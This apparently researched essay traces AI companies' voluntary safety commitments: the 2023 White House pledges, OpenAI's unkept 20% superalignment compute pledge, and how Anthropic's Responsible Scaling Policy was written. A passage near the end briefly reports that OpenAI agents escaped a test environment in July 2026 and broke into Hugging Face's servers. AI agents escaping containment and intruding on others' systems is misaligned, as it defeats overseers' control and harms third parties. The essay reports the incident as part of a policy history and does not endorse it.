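The companies gave diplomatic reasons for agreeing to the White House's request. Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, said the commitments would "create a model for other governments to follow", according to Bloomberg Government's *Biden Vows to Stay ‘Vigilant’ on AI as Firms Unveil Safeguards*. Anna Makanju, OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, said policymakers around the world were considering new laws and the commitments contributed "specific and concrete practices" to that discussion. This suggests that OpenAI wanted legislators to consider its existing practices when drafting those laws. The New York Times report in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser more bluntly described the pledge as an effort to forestall or shape regulation and to show that the companies were taking the technology seriously.

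Congress was not about to pass a licensing law for the companies to forestall. Members had introduced bills that would require licenses for AI companies or create a new federal agency, but they were far from agreeing on anything. The Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer, was still planning at least nine expert forums for September and October, according to VentureBeat's *White House got AI firms to agree to voluntary safeguards*. Axios warned, however, that the commitments fell well short of the pending bills and could become an excuse to go slowly on them.

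The Washington Post reported on 13 July that the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, was investigating OpenAI over its data security and over false statements ChatGPT had made about people. The inquiry may have made OpenAI keener to appear at the White House eight days later. But it cannot be the origin of the pledge, because Zients had said in early June that the commitments were on their way, and it cannot explain why six other companies signed.

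A binding law was coming in Europe, where the European Parliament adopted its version of the AI Act on 14 June. In May, Altman said that OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply, then withdrew the remark within days. In June, Time magazine reported that OpenAI had lobbied European officials in 2022 not to treat general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 as "high risk" in themselves, and that the Parliament's text did not treat them that way. This is the best evidence that at least one signatory worked to soften binding rules while its chief executive was publicly asking for regulation. But OpenAI made that argument before ChatGPT came out, so the surge did not prompt it. The American pledges had no legal effect in Brussels, but they could serve as an example there, which seems to be what Clegg had in mind.

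The most credible threat at home was an executive order, and the companies did not avert it by signing the commitments. The White House said it was preparing the order on the day it announced the commitments, and Biden signed it at the end of October. Buchanan told the Washington AI Network that the order "built on" the commitments, using a wartime law, the Defense Production Act, to make companies report their safety tests to the government. If the companies had hoped to escape mandatory rules from the executive branch, they failed within about three months, but they did better if they had hoped to influence the content, since the order made them report on the kind of testing they had already agreed to do.

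Pre-emption and the official request are therefore compatible explanations. The request explains why the companies made a joint pledge in July 2023 and why it covered the subjects officials had raised in May. The prospect of regulation helps explain why companies went along, and why Meta and Amazon did so as readily as Anthropic. How little the promises required also explains a good deal. Arati Prabhakar, Biden's science adviser, indirectly acknowledged this in Fortune's *White House science adviser says new safeguards against A.I. risks will be* (2023). When the interviewer asked which commitments had been hardest to get, she didn't name any, but said that the market limits how far individual companies can go.

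Signing still carried some legal risk. A lawyer argued in *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren’t Just Voluntary* that the Federal Trade Commission could treat a broken public promise as deception. The commission considers the overall impression a statement leaves on an ordinary consumer, so vague drafting offers less protection than a company might expect. It has used this approach in hundreds of privacy cases, most of which ended in settlements.

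The case that the surge was a necessary cause is stronger for this pledge than for any other made in 2023, though the surge worked through government rather than through the public directly. The administration already had some interest in AI. In October 2022, a month before ChatGPT, it published its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of principles about matters such as algorithmic discrimination. But it did not ask AI companies for a joint public pledge then, and Reed had put AI at the bottom of his list. There is also no sign that the seven companies were planning a common list of promises before officials asked for one. The case that the surge was necessary is much weaker for the conduct the companies promised, because a good part of it was already going on.

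### What the companies did afterward

Nobody set up a way to check whether the companies kept their commitments. Axios found no benchmarks in the text, and the White House could give no timetable for companies to report on their progress. Michigan Public (2023) reported that some of the companies would open their systems to testing at a hacking convention in Las Vegas that August, but it identified no plan for who would do the outside testing after that.

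A year later, Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher, told the newsletter Transformer for its article *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* that companies were technically meeting most of the commitments, but often weakly. Google, Microsoft and Meta paid for reports of some flaws but excluded "jailbreaks", which get a model to ignore its safeguards. Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test for self-replication. Meta answered that it tested for autonomous hacking, which might be a precursor. Meta could also have replied that none of its models had yet passed the industry frontier, in which case the July 2023 commitments did not require the test.

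OpenAI's release of GPT-4o in May 2024 shows how little the testing promise required. A whistleblower told the Washington Post that OpenAI had squeezed its internal tests into one week and planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe. "We basically failed at the process," the person said. But OpenAI had tested the model, and the companies had never agreed on how long testing should take.

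Wang and colleagues made the most thorough assessment. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on the text's wording, such as whether the company has a program to detect insider threats. They applied these to 16 companies, the 15 from 2023 plus Apple, which signed in July 2024. They counted as evidence only what the companies themselves had published by 31 December 2024, not leaks or news reports. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 75.6%, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

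The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Amazon and Meta each had 67%. Apple came last with 13%, although it had been a signatory for only five months.

Companies that signed in July 2023 scored 69% on average, against 45% for those that signed in September. More time to comply is unlikely to be the reason, since both groups had over 15 months. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments were a better fit for the first group's ordinary business. Inflection's result supports this explanation, because it signed in July with the big developers but scored 37%, about the same as most of the September group. However, Microsoft had hired away most of Inflection's staff in early 2024. The other six July signatories, which are the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, had the six highest scores. Being a large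 frontier developer seems to matter more than having signed early.

Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, with an average of 17% and eleven companies at zero. The body of the paper also gives an average of 22.9% for this, and the difference is due entirely to three scoring points that Palantir receives in the detailed scores but not in the summary. Rewards for outside reports of flaws averaged 34%, red-teaming 35% and public reporting 64%. Marking AI content scored far higher, at 92%, but that average is inflated because companies with no audio or image models got the points automatically. The eight that had such models averaged 84%.

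Some individual indicators are more informative than the averages. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which also helps them advertise. Only OpenAI and Anthropic shared non-public information with the government, through agreements with the US AI Safety Institute, and only they had red-teamed for every risk on the list. No company got the point for helping citizens understand the technology.

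A zero in this study means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, not that the company broke its promise. Only the commitment on public reports required companies to publish what they had done. A company that protects its model weights well might not describe its measures because a description would help thieves, so the scores for that commitment are the least reliable. Scores can also be too high, because the researchers gave credit for any constructive step. Meta earned its point on child protection for working with child-safety groups, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. OpenAI got full marks for its rewards program, which Stein-Perlman had faulted for excluding problems with the company's models. Either OpenAI had improved the program by the end of 2024 or the two assessments used different standards.

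The scores also can't show what the companies would have done without the pledge. The researchers did not score the companies before July 2023, and they did not score any company that never signed, such as Elon Musk's xAI. They used automated searches to find what each company had done since the beginning of 2023, so steps taken before the signing could earn points too. Wang and colleagues recognize the problem and recommend that companies report publicly six months after making such commitments, partly to show whether anything changed. Buchanan said in 2024 that companies looked for people misusing their systems partly because of their commitments and partly because it was good for business.

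### The commitments after Biden left office

Donald Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025. He could not revoke the commitments in the same way, because they were the companies' promises rather than government rules, but he could stop asking the companies about them.

Before the inauguration, FedScoop asked all 16 signatories whether they would keep the commitments, and the answers it reported in *Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here* were mostly evasive. Inflection said its commitments remained, Scale AI said it intended to follow through, and Nvidia said its position had not changed. OpenAI, Amazon, IBM and Salesforce sent general statements about working with the government or building responsibly. Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment, and FedScoop quoted nothing from the other seven.

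None of the companies quoted said it was withdrawing. But their answers are a poor guide to what they do, since the three clearest assurances came from companies that Wang and colleagues scored at 50% or less, while Anthropic, which scored 80%, said nothing. Cobun Zweifel-Keegan of the International Association of Privacy Professionals expected companies to keep investing in most of these areas whatever happened to the pledge. Prem Trivedi of New America's Open Technology Institute expected them to face much less pressure to be open about that work.

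OpenAI published its next progress report, *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025), shortly before the Paris summit in February 2025. It dealt specifically with a different set of promises, the commitments from the Bletchley and Seoul summits.

A few weeks later the Midas Project, a watchdog group, noticed that the White House commitments had disappeared from the page where Anthropic tracked its promises. *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (People of Color in Tech, 2025) reported the reply from Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, that the removal was not a change in substance, that the company was working on a fix, and that "We continue to follow the White House Voluntary Commitments." This was clearer than what Anthropic had been willing to tell FedScoop, and it came only after an outside group had caught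 the deletion.

Anthropic still maintains the page and updated it on 23 July 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). Most sections end with a note of related commitments. These notes mention a G7 code of conduct, the Seoul commitments and a separate White House pledge against sexual abuse imagery, but not the 2023 list. This omission is not a withdrawal, since Anthropic keeps its full list of commitments separately and much of the work the page describes is what the company promised in 2023. The page also describes a newer framework that Anthropic wrote to comply with SB 53, California's law on frontier AI. A company that wanted to be released from the 2023 promises could now argue that regulation covering "substantially the same issues" exists, at least for testing and public reports. That would be harder to argue for watermarks or research on bias.

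## OpenAI's pledge of 20% of its compute to superalignment

On 5 July 2023, shortly before the White House commitments, OpenAI pledged in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) to devote "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to superintelligence alignment, which means getting AI systems much smarter than people to do what people intend. OpenAI thought such systems could arrive within the decade and could lead to human extinction, and it admitted that it had no way to control them. No official is known to have asked for the pledge.

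Companies train chatbots to behave well partly by having people judge their answers. This stops working once people can't tell whether an answer is good. OpenAI planned to build an AI system roughly as good at alignment research as a human researcher, then use huge amounts of compute to scale up its work. Along the way, the team would use AI to help people judge other AI systems, search automatically for bad behavior and for signs of it inside the models, and deliberately train misaligned models to check that its tests caught them. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, would lead the team. They gave themselves four years to solve the core technical problems.

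The plan needed a lot of compute, so the 20% was central to it. The pledge had a number and a time limit, which the White House commitments lacked, and it should have been easy to check.

### How much compute OpenAI promised

*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) quotes a person familiar with the superalignment team's work who said nobody ever told the team whether the promise meant 20% each year for four years, 5% a year for four years, or 1% or 2% a year at first and most of the total in the fourth year.

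Suppose that OpenAI had secured 100,000 chips by July 2023 (an invented round number). The three readings would then give the team these amounts:

| Reading | Chips in each of years 1 to 3 | Chips in year 4 | Total, in chips running for a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% each year | 20,000 | 20,000 | 80,000 |
| 5% a year | 5,000 | 5,000 | 20,000 |
| Mostly in year 4 | 1,000 | 17,000 | 20,000 |

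OpenAI promised four times as much compute under the most generous reading as under the others. If it meant to deliver most of the compute in the fourth year, which ends in July 2027, it could have given the team 1% for three years without breaking the pledge.

The pledge also covered only compute "secured to date", so its size was fixed while OpenAI kept growing. If OpenAI's total compute tripled every year, 20,000 chips would be 20% of the total in the first year, about 7% in the second, 2% in the third and 0.7% in the fourth. At 5,000 chips, the share in the fourth year would be below 0.2%. Reported dollar figures also suggest a small share. Farrow and Marantz wrote in the New Yorker that the pledged compute was potentially worth more than a billion dollars. OpenAI has since committed to spending roughly $1.4 trillion over eight years, according to a letter to the company from Senator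 Elizabeth Warren. A billion dollars is about 0.07% of that.

Few people read the pledge so narrowly in 2023. The South China Morning Post reported that the effort would use a fifth of OpenAI's computing power. Leike posted that "20% of compute is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

### Why OpenAI made the pledge

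There is no public account of who proposed the 20% figure, or whether Altman had the White House talks in mind when OpenAI announced it. Most of the evidence about motives comes from what people involved said later, and some of them left the company unhappy.

Altman seems to have been discussing a large gesture on alignment before the superalignment team existed. In passages that Mowshowitz quotes, Farrow and Marantz report that Altman had been talking about endowing a prize, but that over several meetings in the spring of 2023 he dropped the idea and argued for an in-house team instead. Mowshowitz adds that their article gives an example of Altman using similar promises to recruit in late 2022. If so, the idea of a big promise dates from around ChatGPT's release, before public worry had built up. It took its final form in the same spring as the pause letter and the executives' meeting with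 Harris.

Part of the research program also predated the pledge. One of the three aims of Leike's existing alignment team was to train AI systems to do alignment research, and most of that team's members moved to the new one, AIwire reported.

Recruitment is the best-documented motive. OpenAI asked for applicants at both the top and the bottom of its announcement, and told machine learning researchers who had never worked on alignment that "this is your time to make the switch". Leike later described the pledge as a retention tool, which suggests that it also helped OpenAI keep its existing staff. The leaders could have been sincere and still had both motives, but either one would make them want a large, simple number.

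Sutskever seems to have sincerely believed in the superalignment team's work. Testifying in May 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, he said the team had been doing "the most important work for the long term" (Piedmont Exedra (2026)). He also confirmed that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year before the board did so in November 2023, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026), which means he was already considering it when he co-wrote the announcement. There is no sign that Altman knew, and Sutskever was careful enough to send his evidence to the other directors in disappearing messages, so there is little reason to think Altman offered the compute to keep him loyal. There is also no sign that the board asked for the pledge.

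The case for public pressure rests mainly on timing. OpenAI wrote about extinction five weeks after Altman signed the statement on extinction risk, and it announced the pledge publicly rather than only to its staff. But a company that wanted outside applicants would also have announced it publicly. The pledge's wording is evidence against public pressure. The White House list did not cover the long-term control of superintelligence or how much compute a company should devote to safety, and OpenAI mentioned popular worries such as bias and economic disruption only as subjects for its other work.

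OpenAI would probably have set up a similar team without the surge, since it had the people, the research agenda and a need to compete for researchers. It is much harder to say whether it would have publicly promised a fifth of its compute. The surge may have made an impressive figure more attractive. But ChatGPT's success and Microsoft's $10 billion investment in 2023, neither of which came from public fear, also gave OpenAI more compute to promise.

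### What the team received

In May 2024 Kahn spoke to half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who said the team never got anything close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Its compute came out of the company's ordinary budget, which managers reset every quarter. Researchers who needed more between budget meetings could ask for "flex" compute, but leaders routinely turned down the team's requests. The sources said Bob McGrew, a vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, was among those who made the decisions. Neither replied to Kahn, and OpenAI did not comment.

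The team still published some research, including experiments in December 2023 in which a weaker AI model controlled a stronger one. One of Kahn's sources said the compute shortage held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

Four people who worked on or closely with the team later told Farrow and Marantz that it got between 1% and 2% of the company's compute. A researcher said most of this was on the oldest cluster, with the worst chips. The researchers believed that OpenAI was saving better hardware for work that made money, which OpenAI disputes.

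A figure of 1% or 2% is far below 20% each year, but whether it is below 5% a year depends on which total it is measured against. If the four people meant OpenAI's total in early 2024, and that total had grown to two and a half times its July 2023 level, then 2% of it would equal 5% of the earlier amount. The poor chips would make that compute worth less, however. The team would also have received 1% or 2% in the first year if OpenAI planned to deliver most of the compute at the end.

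Murati's reported reaction makes that defense hard to believe. According to Farrow and Marantz, when Leike complained to her about the shortage, she told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic. If she had thought the compute was due in 2026 or 2027, she would presumably have told him to wait.

These accounts may not be fully independent, since their anonymous sources could overlap. Kahn's sources were afraid of losing their jobs or their shares in the company. OpenAI's exit agreements at the time let it take back the vested equity of former employees who criticized it, which gave people who might have described the shortage a strong reason to keep quiet or stay anonymous. Altman said he hadn't known about the provision and that OpenAI had never used it. Leike and William Saunders did speak under their own names. Saunders (2024), a former employee, told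 a Senate hearing that the team's leaders and many key researchers "resigned after struggling to get the resources they needed".

Sutskever and Leike both announced on 14 May 2024 that they were leaving. OpenAI had reportedly already fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a contributor to the superalignment announcement, for leaking (Fortune, 2024). Days after resigning, Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI disbanded the team ten months into its planned four years and told the remaining members, about 25 people, that they would be moved elsewhere in the company.

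Saunders' explanation fits Leike's departure better than Sutskever's. In an October 2025 deposition, Sutskever said he left because of a "big new vision" that became his company Safe Superintelligence (Calcalist's *Ilya Sutskever breaks silence on OpenAI departure*).

### OpenAI's later account of the promise

OpenAI presented the team's end as a reorganization. It said it had folded the researchers into its wider research arm, according to Holmes, in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*. Altman and Brockman thanked Leike and described an approach based more on testing models under development than on theories about controlling future ones. A reasonable argument for the reorganization is that researchers who sit with the people building a model can influence it directly, though they also lose a budget and a leader of their own.

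That summer five senators asked Altman whether OpenAI would honor its commitment to spend 20% of its computing resources on "research on AI safety" (U.S. Senate (2024)). Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, replied that it would do so over multiple years (NDTV, *OpenAI Says Dedicated To Safety In Letter To US Lawmakers*). Altman then posted that "as we said last july", OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to safety efforts across the whole company.

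Altman's version only partly matches what OpenAI wrote in July 2023. The company had said that it expected many teams to contribute, so the compute was never reserved for Leike and Sutskever's team alone. But it had promised the compute for aligning superintelligence, and had described the team's work as additional to its existing work on the safety of products such as ChatGPT. Under Altman's version, OpenAI could count that existing work toward the 20%. The senators had made this easier by asking about AI safety in general.

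Neither Kwon's reported answer nor Altman's post gave figures for how much compute OpenAI had used. In this exchange, a year after the pledge, government pressure got the company to repeat its promise publicly in a looser form, but there is no sign that any team received more compute as a result.

### Fading attention and the loss of Sutskever

One of Kahn's sources said that the compute problems plagued the team from the beginning. The team's first four months ran from July to early November 2023, when governments were preparing for the Bletchley summit and public attention was still high. These dates don't fit well with the idea that OpenAI made the pledge because of public attention and stopped delivering when that attention faded.

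The other five sources put more weight on later events, but they said that the problems "worsened", which implies that problems already existed. All six agreed that the team never got close to its 20%. A low figure in August would be weak evidence that OpenAI was not keeping the pledge, because a new team can't use that much compute in its first weeks. Refused requests would be stronger evidence, as is Murati's remark that the commitment had never been realistic. Fading attention may have made it easier for OpenAI to drop the promise in 2024, but it can't explain why the company did not start keeping it in 2023.

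A rival explanation is that the superalignment team lost Sutskever, who Kahn's sources said was the only member with enough political capital to win arguments over its compute. In mid-November 2023, OpenAI's board voted 4-0 to fire Altman, relying in part on a report by Sutskever, who was one of the four. Hundreds of employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered to hire all of them. Sutskever then reversed his position because, he testified, he was afraid the instability would destroy OpenAI. The board brought Altman back five days after firing him. Sutskever left the board and never returned to work, and Kahn's sources denied reports that he went on leading the team remotely.

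Sutskever's loss of standing probably explains why a shortage turned into a crisis, and perhaps why Leike gave up. A team whose budget comes up every quarter needs someone senior to defend it, and the timing fits the five sources. But Sutskever didn't get the team its 20% even from July to November, when he had his full standing. If he had stayed, the team might well have lasted longer with more compute, though nothing suggests that it would have received the full 20%.

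Early reports of the firing, such as Fortune (2023), described a disagreement between Sutskever and Altman over how fast to commercialize AI and how to limit the harm. The directors' explanations were mostly about honesty. Under oath in 2026, former director Helen Toner described a pattern of behavior involving Altman's "honesty and candor" and his resistance to oversight (Fortune, 2026). Another former director, Tasha McCauley, said the board doubted it could trust what Altman told it. In his report, Sutskever accused Altman of lying and of creating an environment unsuited to developing safe AGI. None of these accounts gives the superalignment team's compute as a reason.

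The November 2023 crisis also complicates the idea that staff can hold a company to its safety promises by threatening to quit. That threat had worked in OpenAI's early years. In the crisis, far more employees made it, but they did so to support the chief executive against the directors who said they were protecting the mission. Researchers who care about safety have leverage only when enough of their colleagues agree with them, or when they are very hard to replace.

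Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI did not settle how much compute the superalignment team received, because the case was about whether OpenAI had betrayed its origins as a nonprofit. The advisory jury sided with OpenAI, and the judge accepted its verdict and dismissed Musk's claims (KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*).

### OpenAI's safety staff since 2024

At the end of 2024 OpenAI also closed its AGI Readiness team, which studied the risks of AGI and how to reduce them, including the danger that a few companies would control most of the world's AI capability. Rosie Campbell, a member of the team, testified at the Musk trial that OpenAI offered its members the chance to find other jobs there. She left because she saw no opening for the work she wanted to do (The Mendocino Voice (2026)). She also worried that the directors who joined the board after the November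 2023 crisis had less experience with safety than those they replaced.

By April 2026 OpenAI had closed most of its safety teams, according to Tech Brew. When Farrow and Marantz asked to interview researchers working on existential safety, a company representative replied, "That's not, like, a thing." Altman told them that OpenAI would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects".

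An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" objected to the impression this gave. In a reply reproduced by Mowshowitz, he wrote that the alignment team still exists, that he is on it, and that it is among the company's largest and most compute-rich research programs. He said it does the same kind of work as the superalignment team, such as looking for deceptive behavior, and that teams usually dissolve because of people rather than functions. Mowshowitz answered that most of this work improves current models and was never likely to be enough for superintelligence.

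Roon gave no figures, but he may well be right. OpenAI has grown so much that the alignment team could by now be using more than 20% of the company's July 2023 compute, even if that is only a small share of its current total. OpenAI could then have met the wording of its pledge after closing the team that the pledge was meant to launch. Safety researchers clearly lost a separate team led by a co-founder.

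The latest dispute is about OpenAI's reported dismissal of three researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI brought in METR, an outside evaluation group, to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. By 2 October the press was reporting that OpenAI had dismissed the three after an internal investigation into their handling of sensitive information (Tech Times UK, *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information*, 2026).

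The researchers then published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports both sides. Korbak said OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems possible to monitor, and the letter says he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. OpenAI answered on 9 October that the three had broken "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not say what they had shared.

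Both sides could be partly right, because a researcher may break a confidentiality rule by telling an outside investigator what the investigator needs to know. Outsiders don't know the details of what the three shared, so they can't tell whether OpenAI would have dismissed people in other departments for the same thing. The researchers say they fear that how the company handled the dismissals has made colleagues less willing to disagree openly about safety. If they are right, safety staff lost influence at OpenAI within three months of an incident that put the company's safety practices back in the news.

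## How Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy came to be written

On 19 September 2023, Anthropic published version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. In it, the company promised to stop training stronger models whenever its safeguards fell behind what the models could do. Eleven weeks earlier, in July, OpenAI had promised compute for safety research, but it had not said what it would do if one of its own models turned out to be dangerous.

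### How version 1.0 worked

Anthropic limited the policy to catastrophes that an AI model causes directly and that would not have happened without it, on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), based loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous pathogens. Each level has one set of safeguards that applies as soon as a model exists, because someone could steal it, and another that applies when people use it.

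| Level | What the model can do | Safeguards for training and storing it | Safeguards for using it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ASL-1 | Nothing that risks a catastrophe (a chess program, for example) | None | None |
| ASL-2, including Claude 2 | Shows early signs of dangerous abilities, too unreliable to be useful | Protect the weights against opportunistic thieves; test for signs of ASL-3 | Good current practice, such as training the model to refuse harmful requests |
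| ASL-3 | Substantially raises the risk of catastrophic misuse, or shows early signs of being able to replicate itself | Make theft unlikely for criminals and terrorists, and expensive for states | Experts try and fail to get catastrophic help from the model; software watches for misuse |
| ASL-4 | Not yet defined | To be defined before Anthropic trains an ASL-3 model | To be defined later |

Models gain abilities during training, so Anthropic had to test often enough to notice a dangerous ability before it fully developed. It promised to test after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", which is roughly the compute that training the model would have taken without any improvements in technique. A more efficient training method therefore counts as an increase. Anthropic also promised to test every three months, because new tools and further tuning can make a finished model more capable.

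Anthropic also tried to make the tests sensitive enough to raise an alarm at about a sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous. If a model would become dangerous at 120 units, for example, the alarm level is 20. In the worst case, Anthropic tests the model at just under 20 units, finds nothing, and tests again at four times that amount, just under 80. The second test raises the alarm, and Anthropic still has some room before 120 to finish its analysis. If the alarm level were 40 units, a third of the danger level, the second test could come at almost 160, when the model was already dangerous. Anthropic could only aim for the one-sixth level, because nobody could calculate the danger level in advance.

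Suppose the model in training can give real help with biological weapons. Anthropic measures this help against what a person could already do with search engines and textbooks, and consults biosecurity experts about where to draw the line. The model's refusals to answer dangerous questions don't affect the assessment, because someone who stole the model could remove them with a little more training. The policy therefore counts any ability that someone could bring out for less than 1% of what the model cost to train.

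If the tests raise an alarm, training can continue only if Anthropic's security already meets the ASL-3 standard for protecting weights. Otherwise Anthropic pauses the training and investigates. It can resume once it has improved its security, or once it has concluded that the tests were too sensitive and written better ones. The policy also sets a condition, absent from the White House commitments, that must be met before anyone uses the model, including Anthropic's own staff. World-class experts must first have failed to get seriously useful weapons advice out of it, with all its safeguards on, after spending at least many dozens of hours on each subject.

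The hardest step is finding out whether the model has the ability. Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) works through nearly the same example and describes the ideal experiment, in which researchers would ask people with no expertise to make and release a weapon, give some of them the model, and compare the results. Nobody can run that experiment, but researchers could use a harmless pathogen that is similarly hard to work with, or have a human expert play the part of a future model to learn where advice helps most. Most tests in 2024 were much cheaper sets of questions about biology or chemistry. Answering questions is easier than making a weapon, so a model that does badly is probably safe, but a good score doesn't show that a model is dangerous.

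Anthropic still judged its own tests. Its board could change the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a panel of outsiders with no financial stake in the company. Anthropic also reserved the right to loosen the rules in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that it was about to cause a global catastrophe. Version 1.0 had no exception for an ordinary competitor getting ahead, though later versions dealt with competitors differently.

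### The idea before and after ChatGPT

The central idea of the RSP is older than ChatGPT. On 9 September 2022, nearly twelve weeks before OpenAI released the chatbot, Beth Barnes advertised two jobs on her new testing project at the Alignment Research Center (ARC). She wrote in *Evaluations project @ ARC is hiring a researcher and a webdev/engineer* (Barnes, 2022) that she wanted to create measurements that labs could make commitments around. For example, a lab that reached a certain capability threshold could commit to training no larger model until it reached a certain threshold of alignment. Anthropic's later policy has the same structure, though most of its conditions concern security and misuse rather than alignment.

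Barnes reported to Paul Christiano, who headed ARC and had worked with Dario Amodei at OpenAI. Holden Karnofsky also advised the project. Outside the companies, these three did most of the work on the general idea.

Amodei's account begins slightly later. In a filmed conversation among Anthropic's co-founders, a speaker who is evidently Amodei said he and Christiano first discussed the idea in "late 2022". They started with a single limit, at which a company would stop scaling up its models until it had solved certain safety problems. Imposing one limit and then lifting it seemed strange, so they moved to a series of thresholds, each with stricter safeguards. They also decided that someone outside Anthropic should design the policy, because other companies would be less likely to adopt a policy designed by a rival. Christiano then worked on the policy while Anthropic worked out how it would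 apply the idea.

"Late 2022" could mean the weeks before ChatGPT or the weeks after it. The speaker's memory for dates is also imperfect, since he recalled Anthropic announcing its policy a month or two after Christiano announced the concept, when Anthropic actually published a week before ARC Evals did. Barnes's advertisement is better evidence because it has a date. Commenters on *Anthropic leadership conversation*, a set of excerpts from the same film, also remembered work on tests for dangerous abilities starting in the spring and summer of 2022. One of them, who was on a team with Barnes that spring, thought the tests were mostly her idea and that of a colleague, Jade Leung.

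By February 2023 the researchers were trying to sign up companies. In *Taking a leave of absence from Open Philanthropy*, Karnofsky (2023) announced that he would take at least three months' leave to work on AI safety, starting with safety standards. Open Philanthropy, which he co-founded, is among the largest funders of work on AI risk, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Holden Karnofsky*. He wrote that there was already "significant interest from some AI labs" in this kind of self-regulation. His post is dated 23 February, a month before the Future of Life Institute's open letter and ten weeks before Vice President Harris met the chief executives. ChatGPT had been out for almost three months, so it may have contributed to the labs' interest. But at least some labs were interested before any official is known to have asked them for promises.

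Barnes explained the strategy in a talk early that year, before OpenAI released GPT-4. The plan in *Safety evaluations and standards for AI* (Barnes 2023) was to write good standards before governments became much involved, "have some friendly labs sign up to them", and then ask governments to make them mandatory. She thought officials would be glad to use work someone else had already done. She thought labs would agree because people who do not expect a dangerous ability soon lose little by promising to respond if it appears. A conditional promise can therefore attract people who disagree about how close the danger is.

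ARC Evals was less certain in public. On an early version of its website, written after ChatGPT's release, it said it was only exploring the possibility of establishing safety standards and wasn't sure it would (METR). The idea was therefore available before the surge, but nobody had yet turned it into a document a company could adopt.

### The proposal and the people behind it

ARC Evals published its general proposal on 26 September 2023. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, as the page is now titled under the group's later name, asked for five components:

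- Limits: which test results would mean that it is unsafe to keep scaling up.
- Protections: which safeguards the company needs to contain the risks.
- Evaluation: how it will catch early warning signs in time.
- Response: whether it is prepared to pause if it can't improve its safeguards quickly.
- Accountability: how outsiders can check that it keeps its promises, and how it may change them.

Anthropic's policy addressed all five, though it was weakest on the last. Anthropic appointed an officer to report to its board and the trust every quarter, and it promised to publish test results where possible, but it gave no outside body the power to check its compliance.

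ARC Evals was more permissive than Anthropic about competition. It suggested that a careful company might keep scaling if others were creating unacceptable risks and the company had tried everything else, including intense lobbying for regulation. The company would have to admit to its staff, its board and the authorities that what it was doing was no longer safe. Anthropic's exception for an extreme emergency was much narrower.

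Karnofsky (2026), *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, gives three goals for his 2023 work with ARC Evals: to push companies to develop safeguards urgently, to try out practices that regulators could later require, and to build agreement about which abilities were dangerous. The first goal depended on companies working hard to avoid the embarrassment of falling short of what they had publicly said safety required. Karnofsky wrote that a large voluntary pause was "not a core goal".

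He wrote this while defending Anthropic's decision to weaken the policy, so he had a reason to play down the pause. But the exception in the 2023 proposal supports his account of what he and ARC Evals wanted. Anthropic itself made a firmer promise. It printed its commitment to pause in bold and promised to manage its finances so that it could afford to pause.

Nick Joseph, an Anthropic co-founder, told Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, that the RSP put safety teams under the same pressure as product teams, because Anthropic could not earn money from an ASL-3 model unless they made it safe to release. Spending a certain amount on safety, or trying hard, would not be enough.

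Karnofsky had family and financial ties to Anthropic. He is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, the sister of its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and has disclosed a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her. He joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work mainly on the RSP. Amodei and Christiano had wanted an outside group to design the policy so that rivals would trust it, but Karnofsky was one of that group's advisers. This makes it hard to treat ARC Evals' proposal as outside pressure on Anthropic. The company's founders and the researchers had been developing the idea together.

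### Writing the policy during the surge

Amodei told the Bletchley summit that he had written several drafts of the RSP from scratch and proposed the system of safety levels himself. Over three months, he and a co-founder together spent the equivalent of roughly eight or nine weeks of full-time work on it, a lot for a document the company could have left to its policy staff.

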